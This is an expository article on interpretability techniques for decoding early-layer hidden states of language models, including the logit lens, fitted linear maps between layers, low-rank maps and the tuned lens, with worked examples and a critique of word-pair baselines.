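# Reading early layers of language models with activation patching and linear maps

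## Early-layer states and their projection onto the vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes one vector of numbers for every piece of the text and outputs a revised vector for each. The model converts only the last layer's vectors into probabilities. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jump to Conclusions* that training therefore optimises the last vectors directly and the earlier ones only implicitly, which leaves the meaning of the earlier ones obscure.

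People can't interpret an early vector by looking at its 1,600 numbers, so any account of what it holds depends on a decoder, a procedure that turns the vector into words or labels. The simplest decoder applies the model's final output step, which normally converts the last layer's vector into word predictions, directly to the early vector. This works surprisingly well in late layers but often badly in early ones (roughly the first quarter to third of the stack). Two other approaches came later. One fits a matrix that maps an early vector to approximately the vector a later layer would have produced. The other, Patchscopes, adapts activation patching, an older technique that replaces a vector in one run of the model with a vector from another run to test whether the output changes. Patchscopes instead inserts the vector into a second text chosen so that the model's continuation puts the vector's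 content into words.

### From text to states and back

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that shows non-specialists the inside of a model, uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and other models split it differently. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors with 1,600 coordinates, and 48 layers.

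A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information only from the vectors at the same position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already at that position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a term that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Its value after a given layer is the hidden state for that layer and position.

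After the last layer, GPT-2 normalises the state: it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each coordinate by a learned weight. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the Colosseum prompt the top token at the last position, "of", should be "Rome". But the model runs this step at every position, so it also makes a prediction for what follows "The" and for what follows "is". (This confused people in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students, who had expected one prediction at the end.)

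### What an early state could hold

Suppose the computation stops after layer 5 of 48, and someone inspects the state at the last token of "Colosseum". They might be looking for any of these:

- The input token, which here is only a fragment of a word.
- The name that the fragment completes. The fragment alone does not settle this, so attention must have brought in the tokens before it.
- Facts about the thing named: that it stands in Rome, that it is an amphitheatre.
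- The next token, "is".
- Tokens further on, such as "Rome", six tokens later. The model cannot see them yet, but the state could already hold a guess.

Training fits the unembedding matrix to extract only the next token. Facts and predicted tokens can also overlap, since "Rome" is both a fact about the Colosseum and a later token. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, applying the unembedding step to the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word. A decoder built for predictions can therefore produce a fact instead, and the token alone doesn't show which it is.

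The usual scores for comparing decoders concern predictions only. Yom Din and colleagues use two. Let $h$ be the true final state at a position, $h'$ the substitute that a decoder produces from an earlier state, and $\delta(\cdot)$ the probabilities that follow from each. Precision@k is the share of cases in which the top token of $\delta(h')$ is among the $k$ most probable tokens of $\delta(h)$. Precision@1 therefore counts exact agreement between the two top tokens. Surprisal is

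$$-\log \delta(h)\big[\arg\max \delta(h')\big],$$

the negative log of the probability that the model's final output gives to the decoder's top token. To take invented numbers: if the final output gives "Rome" 0.80 and "Naples" 0.02, a decoder whose top token is "Rome" scores 1 on Precision@1 with a surprisal of 0.22 (in natural logarithms). One whose top token is "Naples" scores 0 with a surprisal of 3.9. Surprisal gives some credit for a near miss where Precision@1 gives none.

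Both scores measure agreement with the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. A decoder that perfectly recovered the name "Colosseum" from layer 5 would ordinarily score zero on Precision@1, because the model's output at that position is "is". A low score is therefore evidence about predictions, but only weak evidence about the rest of the list.

### Setting the later layers to zero

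The simple decoder is the vocabulary projection, better known as the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it in three lines. Write $h_\ell$ for the state entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for what that layer adds:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell) \qquad (1)$$

Apply this repeatedly up to the last layer $L$, then normalise and multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The model's output scores become a function of the early state plus everything added after it:

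$$\text{output}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U \qquad (2)$$

Now set the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U \qquad (3)$$

Equation (2) is exact for the common design in which each layer normalises its input before using it. All of the approximation enters at equation (3), and it is drastic. Each term in the sum depends on states that the earlier terms have already changed and, through attention, on the states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. The projection discards all of these terms. After the last layer there are no terms left to discard, so the projection reproduces the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses this as a check on every prompt.

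Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) omit the normalisation from the projection in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, their survey of interpretability methods. Omitting it often has little effect on the ranking of tokens, but it changes the probabilities, because a longer vector gives a more peaked distribution.

Equation (3) can give a sensible answer partly because layers tend to make small changes in a useful direction. Belrose and colleagues measured this in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model from 2023. For every layer, the cosine between the layer's addition and the gradient of the prediction error was negative at least 95% of the time, meaning that the addition reduced the error. The cosines were small, never above 0.05 in magnitude, but far larger than chance would give in a space of that dimension. They also deleted each layer in turn. Deleting the first seriously damaged the model's predictions,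 while deleting any other single layer barely raised its error. Deleting one layer leaves the others to compensate, whereas projecting from layer 5 removes every later layer at once, so this experiment doesn't show that the later additions can be ignored.

### The projection on GPT-2

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and tried it on the 48-layer GPT-2. The plots show the top token at every second layer as the model processes part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the projection gives "million" at an intermediate stage and later gives a comma, while the text has "billion". After "an aut", it gives "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". In general, the top tokens are nonsense in some very early layers, then words of the right part of speech or register, then good guesses well before the final layer,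 although some of these phases are missing in places.

After one layer of GPT-2, the projected distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and, transposed, for unembedding, so a state that stayed close to its starting vector would project to the input token. nostalgebraist had expected the projections to match the input at first and flip gradually to the output somewhere in the middle, but this almost never happened.

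Readers of the post then pointed out that the measure behind this claim, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is not a distance, so a jump that is large when measured from the output need not be large when measured from the input. When nostalgebraist re-plotted the data, the jump shrank. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is too high to say the model had discarded it.

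One example in the post is more informative than the averages. In a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". The model must have kept the first "plasma" in some usable form to copy it, but the projection at the predicting position ranks the word poorly until the very last layers. nostalgebraist called the method a lens because it shows some of the information in the states and leaves out other information.

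### Where it broke down

GPT-2 was a favourable case for this projection. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and could extract little of use. A variant that keeps the model's last layer, projecting $h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)$ instead of $h_\ell$, helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show this variant on GPT-Neo-2.7B with a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, and no interpretable predictions appear before layer 21 of 32. This is a single prompt judged by eye, so it doesn't measure how often the projection gives interpretable predictions.

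They measured bias over far more text. They averaged the projected probabilities over every position in a dataset, which gives each vocabulary token a single overall share, did the same for the model's final outputs, and took the KL divergence between the two. A decoder that was noisy but had no consistent bias would score near zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the last layer kept, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Four bits means that the projection gives tokens one sixteenth of the share the model gives them, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own shares, and five bits means one thirty-second. The outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. A bias of 4 to 5 bits makes it hard to read the layer-by-layer sequence as a model changing its estimate in response to evidence, because much of the change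 is just the bias shrinking.

The projection failed differently in BLOOM and OPT-125M, both from 2022, where its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. nostalgebraist had looked for this pattern in GPT-2 and hardly found it. The same formula thus yields early guesses about the output in one model and repeats the input in another, and users cannot tell from the formula which to expect.

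Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to several properties of the states.

Equation (3) replaces the later layers' additions with zero, but the average of those additions may be far from zero. Suppose they include the same constant vector for every text. The final normalisation and the unembedding matrix were trained only on states that include this vector, so applying them to a state without it can produce nonsense scores, even if the state already contains the right prediction.

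In 2023, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of Pythia 12B's states at each layer, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. A direction may therefore represent one thing at the last layer, where the unembedding matrix is applied, and something else thirty layers earlier.

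**A few very large coordinates.** In the same model, two coordinates with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. They distort the effect of normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation across coordinates. In a state with 5,000 coordinates of size about 1, two coordinates of size 100 raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 2.2, so every other coordinate shrinks by more than half before it reaches the unembedding matrix. Such large coordinates are spread unevenly over the layers, so the distortion varies with depth. When Belrose and colleagues removed the two coordinates, a smooth drift remained, so they do not fully explain the drift.

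*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another possibility: a state at layer 2 may be storing low-level information about position that is orthogonal to the unembedding matrix. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because GPT-2's matrix holds 50,257 token vectors in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and unless those vectors fail to span the space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. A weaker version is quite plausible, in which the information lies along directions that barely affect the token scores, or that raise all of them equally and so leave the probabilities unchanged. The projection would then be hard to interpret because the state contains little information about the next token, not because it uses different coordinates.

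### Working around it in 2026

The projection is still widely used because it needs no training and runs in seconds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the projection's critical limitation as the assumption that a hidden state is already in the format the output layer expects. Most recent users know about this limitation and work around it.

Some studies avoid the early layers. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) study how a model transliterates words from one script to another. They count how often the projection's top token is a piece of the word in Latin letters with a probability above 0.1, and find such pieces at non-trivial rates when the target script is Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek. They count only in the last ten layers (of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), where they had found the readouts coherent. This is a sensible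 precaution, but the result cannot show whether the Latin form was present in earlier layers.

They also ran into a limit set by the tokenizer, which applies at every layer. A projection can only show tokens in the vocabulary, and newer tokenizers, including Llama 3's, split Devanagari characters into byte-level pieces. For their illustration they went back to Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model whose vocabulary has whole Devanagari characters.

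*Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, projects every layer of a 28-layer model onto the vocabulary. The probability of the forbidden word stays near zero through layer 21, regardless of the instruction or the outcome. Runs that obey the instruction diverge from runs that break it only in layers 22 to 27. *Semantic Gravity Wells* interprets the near-zero probabilities as a sign that the model has not yet settled on any token. The late divergence is reasonably well supported, since the projection is most reliable in those layers. The near-zero probabilities are much weaker evidence that the model is undecided, because they would also appear if the earlier layers represented the word in different coordinates from those the projection reads.

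When the projection shows nothing, a second decoder can check whether the hidden state still holds information. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a small classifier, called a probe, at every layer to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe does not use the unembedding matrix, so it can succeed where the projection fails, but it detects only what it was trained to predict. Another option is to replace the raw projection with the tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer before projecting. *What do your logits know?* (2026) works with projections of this kind.

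The readouts can mislead even in the late layers, where they look good. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues class the projection as correlational evidence, and Lincroft and colleagues pair it with activation patching in their tool. A user who sees "France" at "Tower" can then move that state into another prompt and check whether the output changes.

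### A prediction in other coordinates, or no prediction at all

The projection of an early state can come out as gibberish for two different reasons. The first is that the state's information is in different coordinates from those of the final state, which nostalgebraist illustrated with a thought experiment. Imagine a model that does exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer also rotates the vector arbitrarily and the next layer takes the rotation into account. The model would lose no information and produce the same output, but projecting its intermediate states would be useless. If the later layers only had to apply a rotation $R$ to an early state $h_\ell$, the final state would be $h_\ell R$, and anyone who knew $R$ could recover the full prediction by multiplying $h_\ell$ by it before projecting. Real transformers are trained in ways that discourage arbitrary rotations, since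 each layer adds to the previous state, but the covariance measurements show that the coordinates still drift.

The second explanation is that the model has not yet computed a prediction, so no change of coordinates can recover one from the state. The state would instead contain information that later layers use to work out the next word, such as that a name is complete or that the text is about ancient buildings.

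An early-layer state may be illegible when projected onto the vocabulary because its content is in other coordinates, or because that content doesn't correspond to a recognisable category of words. Both seem to occur, sometimes in one model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a transformer whose internal units act as bounded detectors, so what a unit responds to can be observed separately from what it writes into the residual stream. In the middle layers, the raw projection of what the units wrote was illegible. A tuned lens for each layer revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the raw projection did, as expected if the content was in other coordinates. Even with this correction, only about half of the feed-forward detectors wrote something that decoded to a recognisable category of words, though most responded selectively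 to their inputs. Those that did not decode tended to carry abstract concepts. Oskin designed this model to be legible, so the proportion that decodes may differ in ordinary models.

It is hard to tell whether an early-layer state records the input token or roughly predicts the next one. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 might store "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", in which case the same vector would do both. A matrix fitted on enough text could also learn which tokens tend to follow which, and then produce the right next token from a state that encodes only the current one.

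## Fitting a linear map from an early layer to a later one

We don't know in advance which rotation would carry an early state into the final layer's coordinates, and real layers do more than rotate. But every run of a model produces matched pairs of early and late states. With enough pairs, we can estimate the matrix that best maps early states to late ones. Yom Din and colleagues do this with ordinary linear regression, for any two layers of a model.

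### The regression

They run a sentence through the model, pick one position at random, and record the state at that position after layer $\ell$ and again after a later layer $\ell'$. They repeat this for 9,000 random sentences from Wikipedia. With states written as columns, they then look for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the sentences $s$:

$$A_{\ell',\ell}=\arg\min_{A}\sum_{s}\lVert A\,h_s^{\ell}-h_s^{\ell'}\rVert^2$$

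This problem has an exact solution. Let $X$ hold the early states as its columns and $Y$ the matching late states. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $A$ is zero, which gives $A\,XX^\top = YX^\top$ and therefore

$$A = YX^\top\,(XX^\top)^{-1},$$

as long as $XX^\top$ is invertible. To read an early state, one multiplies it by the matrix fitted for the last layer and then applies the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix.

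For the largest GPT-2, the matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million. Each row is a separate regression with 1,600 coefficients and 9,000 observations. That is fewer than six observations per coefficient, enough to determine a solution but few enough to risk overfitting, so the scores below come from 3,000 sentences not used in the fit.

The map has no added constant, although a constant offset between layers is one reason the direct projection fails. A matrix alone can still produce this offset if the early states all have roughly the same value along some direction, because it can multiply that value to give the required offset.

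The same matrix is applied to the state at every position, one state at a time, so it cannot bring in anything from the rest of the sentence. It can re-express what the early state already contains. It can also encode what usually follows from such a state, learned from the training pairs, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's states have two coordinates and its vocabulary has two words. The unembedding matrix uses the first coordinate as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog", so a final state of $(1,0)$ means "cat" and $(0,1)$ means "dog". The early layer uses different coordinates, representing "cat" as $(0,1)$ and "dog" as $(-1,0)$.

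Direct projection gets cat wrong, since $(0,1)$ scores 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". It gets dog right, but only because $(-1,0)$ scores −1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". It therefore outputs "dog" for both. Regression on the two pairs gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

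The matrix is a quarter turn, and both words now come out correctly.

Now suppose the early state $(0,1)$ ends as "cat" in half the contexts and as "dog" in the other half, because a later attention layer brings in an earlier word that determines which. The dog state stays as it was. The regression has to give one answer for $(0,1)$, and the answer with the least squared error is the average, $(0.5,0.5)$. Its squared error is 0.5 in every case, whereas always answering $(1,0)$ would give an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1. The fit therefore averages out whatever the later layers take from the context.

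If the split were 70 to 30, the fit would return $(0.7,0.3)$. Its top token would always be "cat", which would match the model's final output in 70% of cases. So a readout can score well just because one outcome is more common, even if the state doesn't determine which outcome will occur.

### Results on GPT-2 and BERT

Yom Din and colleagues fitted these maps on the 48-layer GPT-2 and on a 24-layer version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a blanked-out word using the text on both sides. For BERT they used only the states at the blank.

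They first measured how well the mapped states match the true later ones, using $r^2$, the share of a coordinate's variance that the map accounts for, averaged over all coordinates. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always returning the average state. In both models the fitted map scored higher than the unchanged early state throughout the network. In BERT the unchanged state failed completely to approximate the later one for most pairs of layers. But the average weights all coordinates equally, including those the unembedding matrix barely uses, so a good $r^2$ doesn't guarantee good predictions.

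The map predicted the model's output much better than direct projection did. In GPT-2's early layers, its Precision@1 was 28 to 45%. Its top token was among the model's five most probable in 52 to 74% of cases and among the ten most probable in 62 to 82%. Up to layer 44 of 48, its Precision@1 was more than 20 points above the projection's. The smaller GPT-2 models, with 12, 24 and 36 layers, gave nearly the same curves when plotted against the fraction of the depth, but the curves for the two sizes of BERT did not overlap in this way.

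In the first ten layers of BERT, the projection scored close to zero whether $k$ was 1, 5 or 10, while the map scored between 8 and 52%. One example is the sentence "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a blank. At layer 4, the projection's top five include "fellowship", "employment" and "agreement", and the map's are "time", "it", "her", "them" and "work". At layer 12, the projection still gives words like "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the map gives the years from 2006 to 2010. BERT's own final top five are all months, led by September. The years would count as misses on Precision@1, but they suggest that by the middle of the network the state already encodes that a date belongs in the blank.

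To capture successes of this kind, Yom Din and colleagues took 50 news sentences, read BERT's state at every layer, and counted by hand how many of the top five tokens were grammatically plausible in the sentence. On average, 85.4% of the map's tokens were plausible, compared with 52.8% of the projection's. The projection had more plausible tokens than the map in fewer than 4.3% of the 1,250 cases. These averages include the last layers, where the two readouts converge, so the gap is probably wider in early layers. But grammatical plausibility is a weak test, because a decoder that falls back on words such as "it" and "time" will often pass.

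The maps also transferred between kinds of text. On the 24-layer models, Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps on news sentences and tested them on Wikipedia, then did the reverse. GPT-2's Precision@1 fell by 5.5% and 8% relative to maps fitted on the matching text. BERT's fell by 0.1% in one direction and rose by 1.1% in the other. Both sources are edited English prose, so we can't tell from these results how well the maps would work on code, dialogue or another language.

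### Replacing one part of a layer at a time

The map from layer $\ell$ to the end replaces everything in between. Yom Din and colleagues also tried replacing only one kind of component at a time in the 24-layer GPT-2. For attention, they fitted a matrix at each layer that predicts attention's output at a position from the normalised state at the same position. They then ran the model onward from layer $\ell$ with these matrices in place of attention and the feed-forward networks intact. They did the same for the feed-forward networks and for the normalisation steps.

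From about layer 7, each of these partial replacements predicted the final output better than the single map did. Replacing attention reduced precision the least, which is surprising because attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Once a matrix replaces it, no position can receive information from the others after layer $\ell$. Yom Din and colleagues speculate that the model brings in much of the context early, and that late attention matters only in more delicate cases. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the ranking, which is that replacing the other components disturbs the attention that remains, and the damage builds up over layers. Their inputs were also single sentences, so there was little distant context for late attention to bring in.

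The attention result shows that, from layer 7 on, applying the model's own feed-forward networks to the state at one position gives a better prediction than applying a single matrix. So the state contains information about the final output that no single linear map extracts, and the remaining layers have to compute it.

Yom Din and colleagues also used the map for early exit, which stops the computation once an intermediate prediction is confident enough. They counted a prediction as confident when the gap between the two highest probabilities passed a threshold. At 95% agreement with the full model, the map saved about 3.3 of GPT-2's 24 layers, compared with 1.4 for the plain projection. For BERT, the map saved 4.8 layers and the plain projection saved 3.5.

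### Low-rank maps

Using a full matrix for every layer takes many more parameters as models grow. In Phi-3 Mini, a 32-layer Microsoft model from 2024, the state has 3,072 coordinates, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries and the full set has more than 292 million. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (Seshadri, 2024) replaced each matrix with the product of two thin ones, which reduce the state to 1% of its width and then expand it again. The reduced state has 16 numbers for the 48-layer GPT-2, 30 for Phi-3 Mini and 40 for the 32-layer Llama-2 7B.

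Seshadri fitted them by gradient descent on the same squared error, with the same numbers of Wikipedia sentences. The plain version collapsed on GPT-2. Normalising each input coordinate first fixed this, and the normalised version still had over 97% fewer parameters than the full map. It scored below the full map on all three models, but above direct projection for at least the first half of the layers. The full map must therefore beat projection over those layers too, which extends the 2023 result to two newer models. (Seshadri's full maps had less data to go on, with only about two training sentences per coefficient in Llama-2 7B.)

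In Phi-3 Mini, the narrow map from layer 4 to layer 32 reduces the state to 30 numbers and still beats projecting all 3,072, which Seshadri found surprising. Because every final state this map can produce lies in a 30-dimensional subspace, the readout could extract the part of speech and the most common next words, but probably not enough to tell thousands of names apart.

The narrow maps also usually matched the last few layers better than the next layer, whereas the full maps did best over short jumps. This is probably because states in neighbouring layers are nearly identical, and a rank-16 matrix cannot copy a 1,600-dimensional state. Adding a low-rank correction to the identity avoids this problem, because the identity copies the state and the correction only has to represent the change.

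Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, use that form, but train it to match the model's output distribution instead of its final state. On the 12-layer GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, they compared rank-64 corrections with full matrices trained the same way. Their top tokens matched in 88.8% of cases at the last layer, 70.3% on average over layers, and only 56.7% at layer 0. Layer 0 also improved most slowly as they raised the rank. This makes sense if a map from layer 0 has to work as a table of likely next words, with an entry for each current token, since such a table has little reason to be low-rank.

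They also found that compressing a full matrix after training works badly. Cutting the last layer's matrix to rank 64 raised its error, measured as KL divergence from the model's output, by 54%, while training at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full matrix. Not all of the directions in a full matrix are therefore necessary for its predictions, and its entries are a poor guide to what the model computes between the two layers.

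### Fits on other models

Chang and Bergen (*Bigram Subnetworks*, 2025) fitted maps from every layer to the final layer on far more data, about 128,000 tokens of web text. They used ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, because strongly correlated coordinates make the entries of an ordinary fit unstable. They measured how much each matrix rotates the state from the angles of its complex eigenvalues. The size of an eigenvalue describes stretching, and its angle describes rotation. (The quarter turn in the cat and dog example has eigenvalues $\pm i$, at 90 degrees.) In the 36-layer GPT-2, the median angle was 70.5 degrees for the map from the starting vectors to the final states, and 46.3 degrees for the map from the states after one layer.

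The fitted maps contain a good deal of rotation, and the first layer removes about a third of it. But the measure ignores how strongly the map shrinks each direction. An angle means little where the map shrinks a direction almost to nothing, and maps that predict poorly will have many such directions.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports a case that looks much like the toy example. A task vector is a vector that, when added to a hidden state, makes the model perform a task without seeing examples of it. Projecting early-layer task vectors directly gives random tokens. Rotating them first with a map fitted from their layer to the last gives words related to the task. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the early vectors had usable content in other coordinates, because the map was fitted on states from runs in which the task vector was already present. The final states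 in those runs lean towards the task's vocabulary, and a regression could learn that lean from its targets alone.

Engineers now use the same regression to shrink models. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces a run of consecutive layers with a linear map fitted on a small calibration set, then merges the map into the weights of the last layer before the gap. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) compares this with its own correction, which starts from the whole hidden state, adds a constant and treats each deleted layer separately. With 256 calibration samples, the *SHIFT-LLM* correction kept higher average accuracy in every combination of model and pruning method tested. On Vicuna-7B, with one order of deletion, adding the *ReplaceMe* map left the model substantially worse than deleting the layers without any correction. A least-squares fit to the states can therefore damage the outputs. *ReplaceMe* picks the layers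 whose removal matters least, so its successes are weak evidence about long jumps from the start of the network.

The regression can also predict the state at a later position. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) fits such a map for GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, using 100,000 training tokens. In the phrase "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the map is trained to take the state at "in" and predict the final-layer state at the next position, where the model would produce "York" after "New". A linear model that outputs vocabulary scores directly, without reusing the unembedding matrix, did about equally well.

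### How much of this is word-pair statistics?

Yom Din and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and BERT "often predict the final output already in early layers", but a simpler explanation for the GPT-2 result needs to be ruled out first.

At layer 0, before any attention, the state at a position is the embedding of the current token plus a vector for the position. It contains nothing about the other words. A map from there can only guess what usually follows this token, with some adjustment for where it stands in the sentence. Leaving position aside, let $p(t)$ be the frequency of token $t$, and $f(w\mid t)$ the share of its occurrences at which the model's top prediction is $w$. No decoder that has only the current token can exceed a Precision@1 of

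$$\sum_t p(t)\,\max_w f(w\mid t).$$

If the model predicts "the" after 40% of the occurrences of "of" (an invented figure), a decoder that always outputs "the" there will match the model 40% of the time without using the rest of the sentence. A regression from layer 0 should do somewhat worse than such a decoder, because its 9,000 training examples cover at most 18% of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. For the rest, it has to rely on their embeddings being similar to those of tokens in the sample.

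Yom Din and colleagues report no such baseline. The nearest measurement is on other models. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained transformers on Wikipedia, counted which tokens follow which in the training text, and checked how often the most frequent continuation was also the model's top prediction on new articles. The figures for the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, make a useful yardstick:

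| Guess based on | Agreement with the model's top token |
|---|---|
| The current token only | 24.3% |
| Up to the last two tokens | 36.8% |
| Up to the last three tokens | 42.9% |
| Up to the last seven tokens | 43.9% |

Two smaller models gave 24.7% and 25.9% for the current token alone. A different model gave 30% on a set of simple children's stories. Pal and colleagues did plot a word-pair baseline of 20.1% beside their linear maps, but it was for the token after next, and only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

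GPT-2's early-layer scores range from 28 to 45%, or from slightly above the first row of the table to slightly above the last. The comparison is rough because the models, vocabularies and texts all differ. The word-pair figure is probably too low for this comparison, because Nguyen tested on sequences of 2,048 tokens while Yom Din and colleagues used single sentences. With less context, GPT-2's own predictions should stay closer to word-pair statistics. I expect a word-pair baseline on those single sentences to account for most of the lowest score, and counts over short phrases for a good part of the highest.

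The first layer of these models seems to compute something like a word-pair table. Chang and Bergen searched for the smallest set of weights that reproduces word-pair predictions when all other weights are zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights (excluding the embeddings) were enough for a correlation of 0.959 with the true word-pair values, compared token by token. More of these weights were in the first layer's feed-forward network than in any other component. Deleting the set ruined the model, which then repeated a single frequent word, while deleting a random set of the same size had almost no effect. In the 12-layer Pythia 160M, such a set on its own also reproduced the first layer's rotation towards the final states, with the median angle falling from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. A linear map fitted at layer 1 or 2 will therefore recover a word-pair prediction, which the model depends on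 but usually revises in later layers.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured how often early layers decode to common words. They read four models with the tuned lens, which trains its maps on output distributions. At layer 1 of the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early guesses. It had replaced nearly all of the layer 1 guesses that were outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues describe the model as guessing from frequencies. However, the tuned lens could produce the same pattern by itself, because any map trained to do well on average will turn an uninformative state into common words.

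Common words also inflate the scores for larger $k$, because words such as "the" are among the model's ten most probable tokens at many positions. The 62 to 82% for GPT-2 is therefore weaker evidence of early prediction than it looks. The early-exit experiment gives more direct evidence. At 95% agreement, the 24-layer GPT-2 still needed nearly 21 layers on average, even though the system could stop early wherever it was confident. The claim holds for GPT-2 if "often" means in roughly a third of cases, many of them easy, but it doesn't hold for most of the text.

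This objection applies less to BERT's result. The input token at the blank is the same in every sentence, so the layer-0 state there varies only with position, and word pairs cannot help. A map from layer 0 must therefore return nearly the same guess each time. Yom Din and colleagues report that more than 25% of the final predictions already appear by layer 3 of 24. A constant guess is unlikely to do that well, since the ten most common tokens together make up only about a quarter of the text in English Wikipedia. Most of the correct predictions at layer 3 must therefore depend on information about other words in the sentence, which attention brought in within three layers.

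## Maps trained on output distributions or on causal effects

The tuned lens has almost the same form as a least-squares map, but Belrose and colleagues fit it to the model's output probabilities instead of its final states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute it from how small changes to an early state affect what the model produces later, without fitting it to an output. Each method gives one matrix per layer, and matrices from different methods can produce quite different words from the same state.

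### Matching the output distribution

For a state $h_\ell$, the tuned lens is

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The constant vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the later layers' additions, which the plain projection sets to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the drift in coordinates. Belrose and colleagues choose both to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q$:

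$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Suppose the model gives "Rome" 0.8 and "Naples" 0.2. A lens that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits, and one that swaps the two probabilities has a divergence of 1.2 bits. The target is the model's own output, even where that output is wrong, so learning facts the model doesn't use would not reduce the lens's divergence.

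It matters what this loss rewards when the early state leaves the outcome open. Suppose the same state occurs in many contexts, which end in output distributions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with mean $\bar p$. The lens must give one $q$ for all of them. The average divergence is

$$\frac1n\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q)=\text{constant}-\sum_v \bar p(v)\log q(v),$$

which is smallest at $q=\bar p$. If a state indicates only that a colour comes next, a sufficiently flexible lens will therefore return the usual mix of colours, with the most common one on top. If it can get nothing from the state, it will return the model's average output, and its top token will be one of the commonest in the language.

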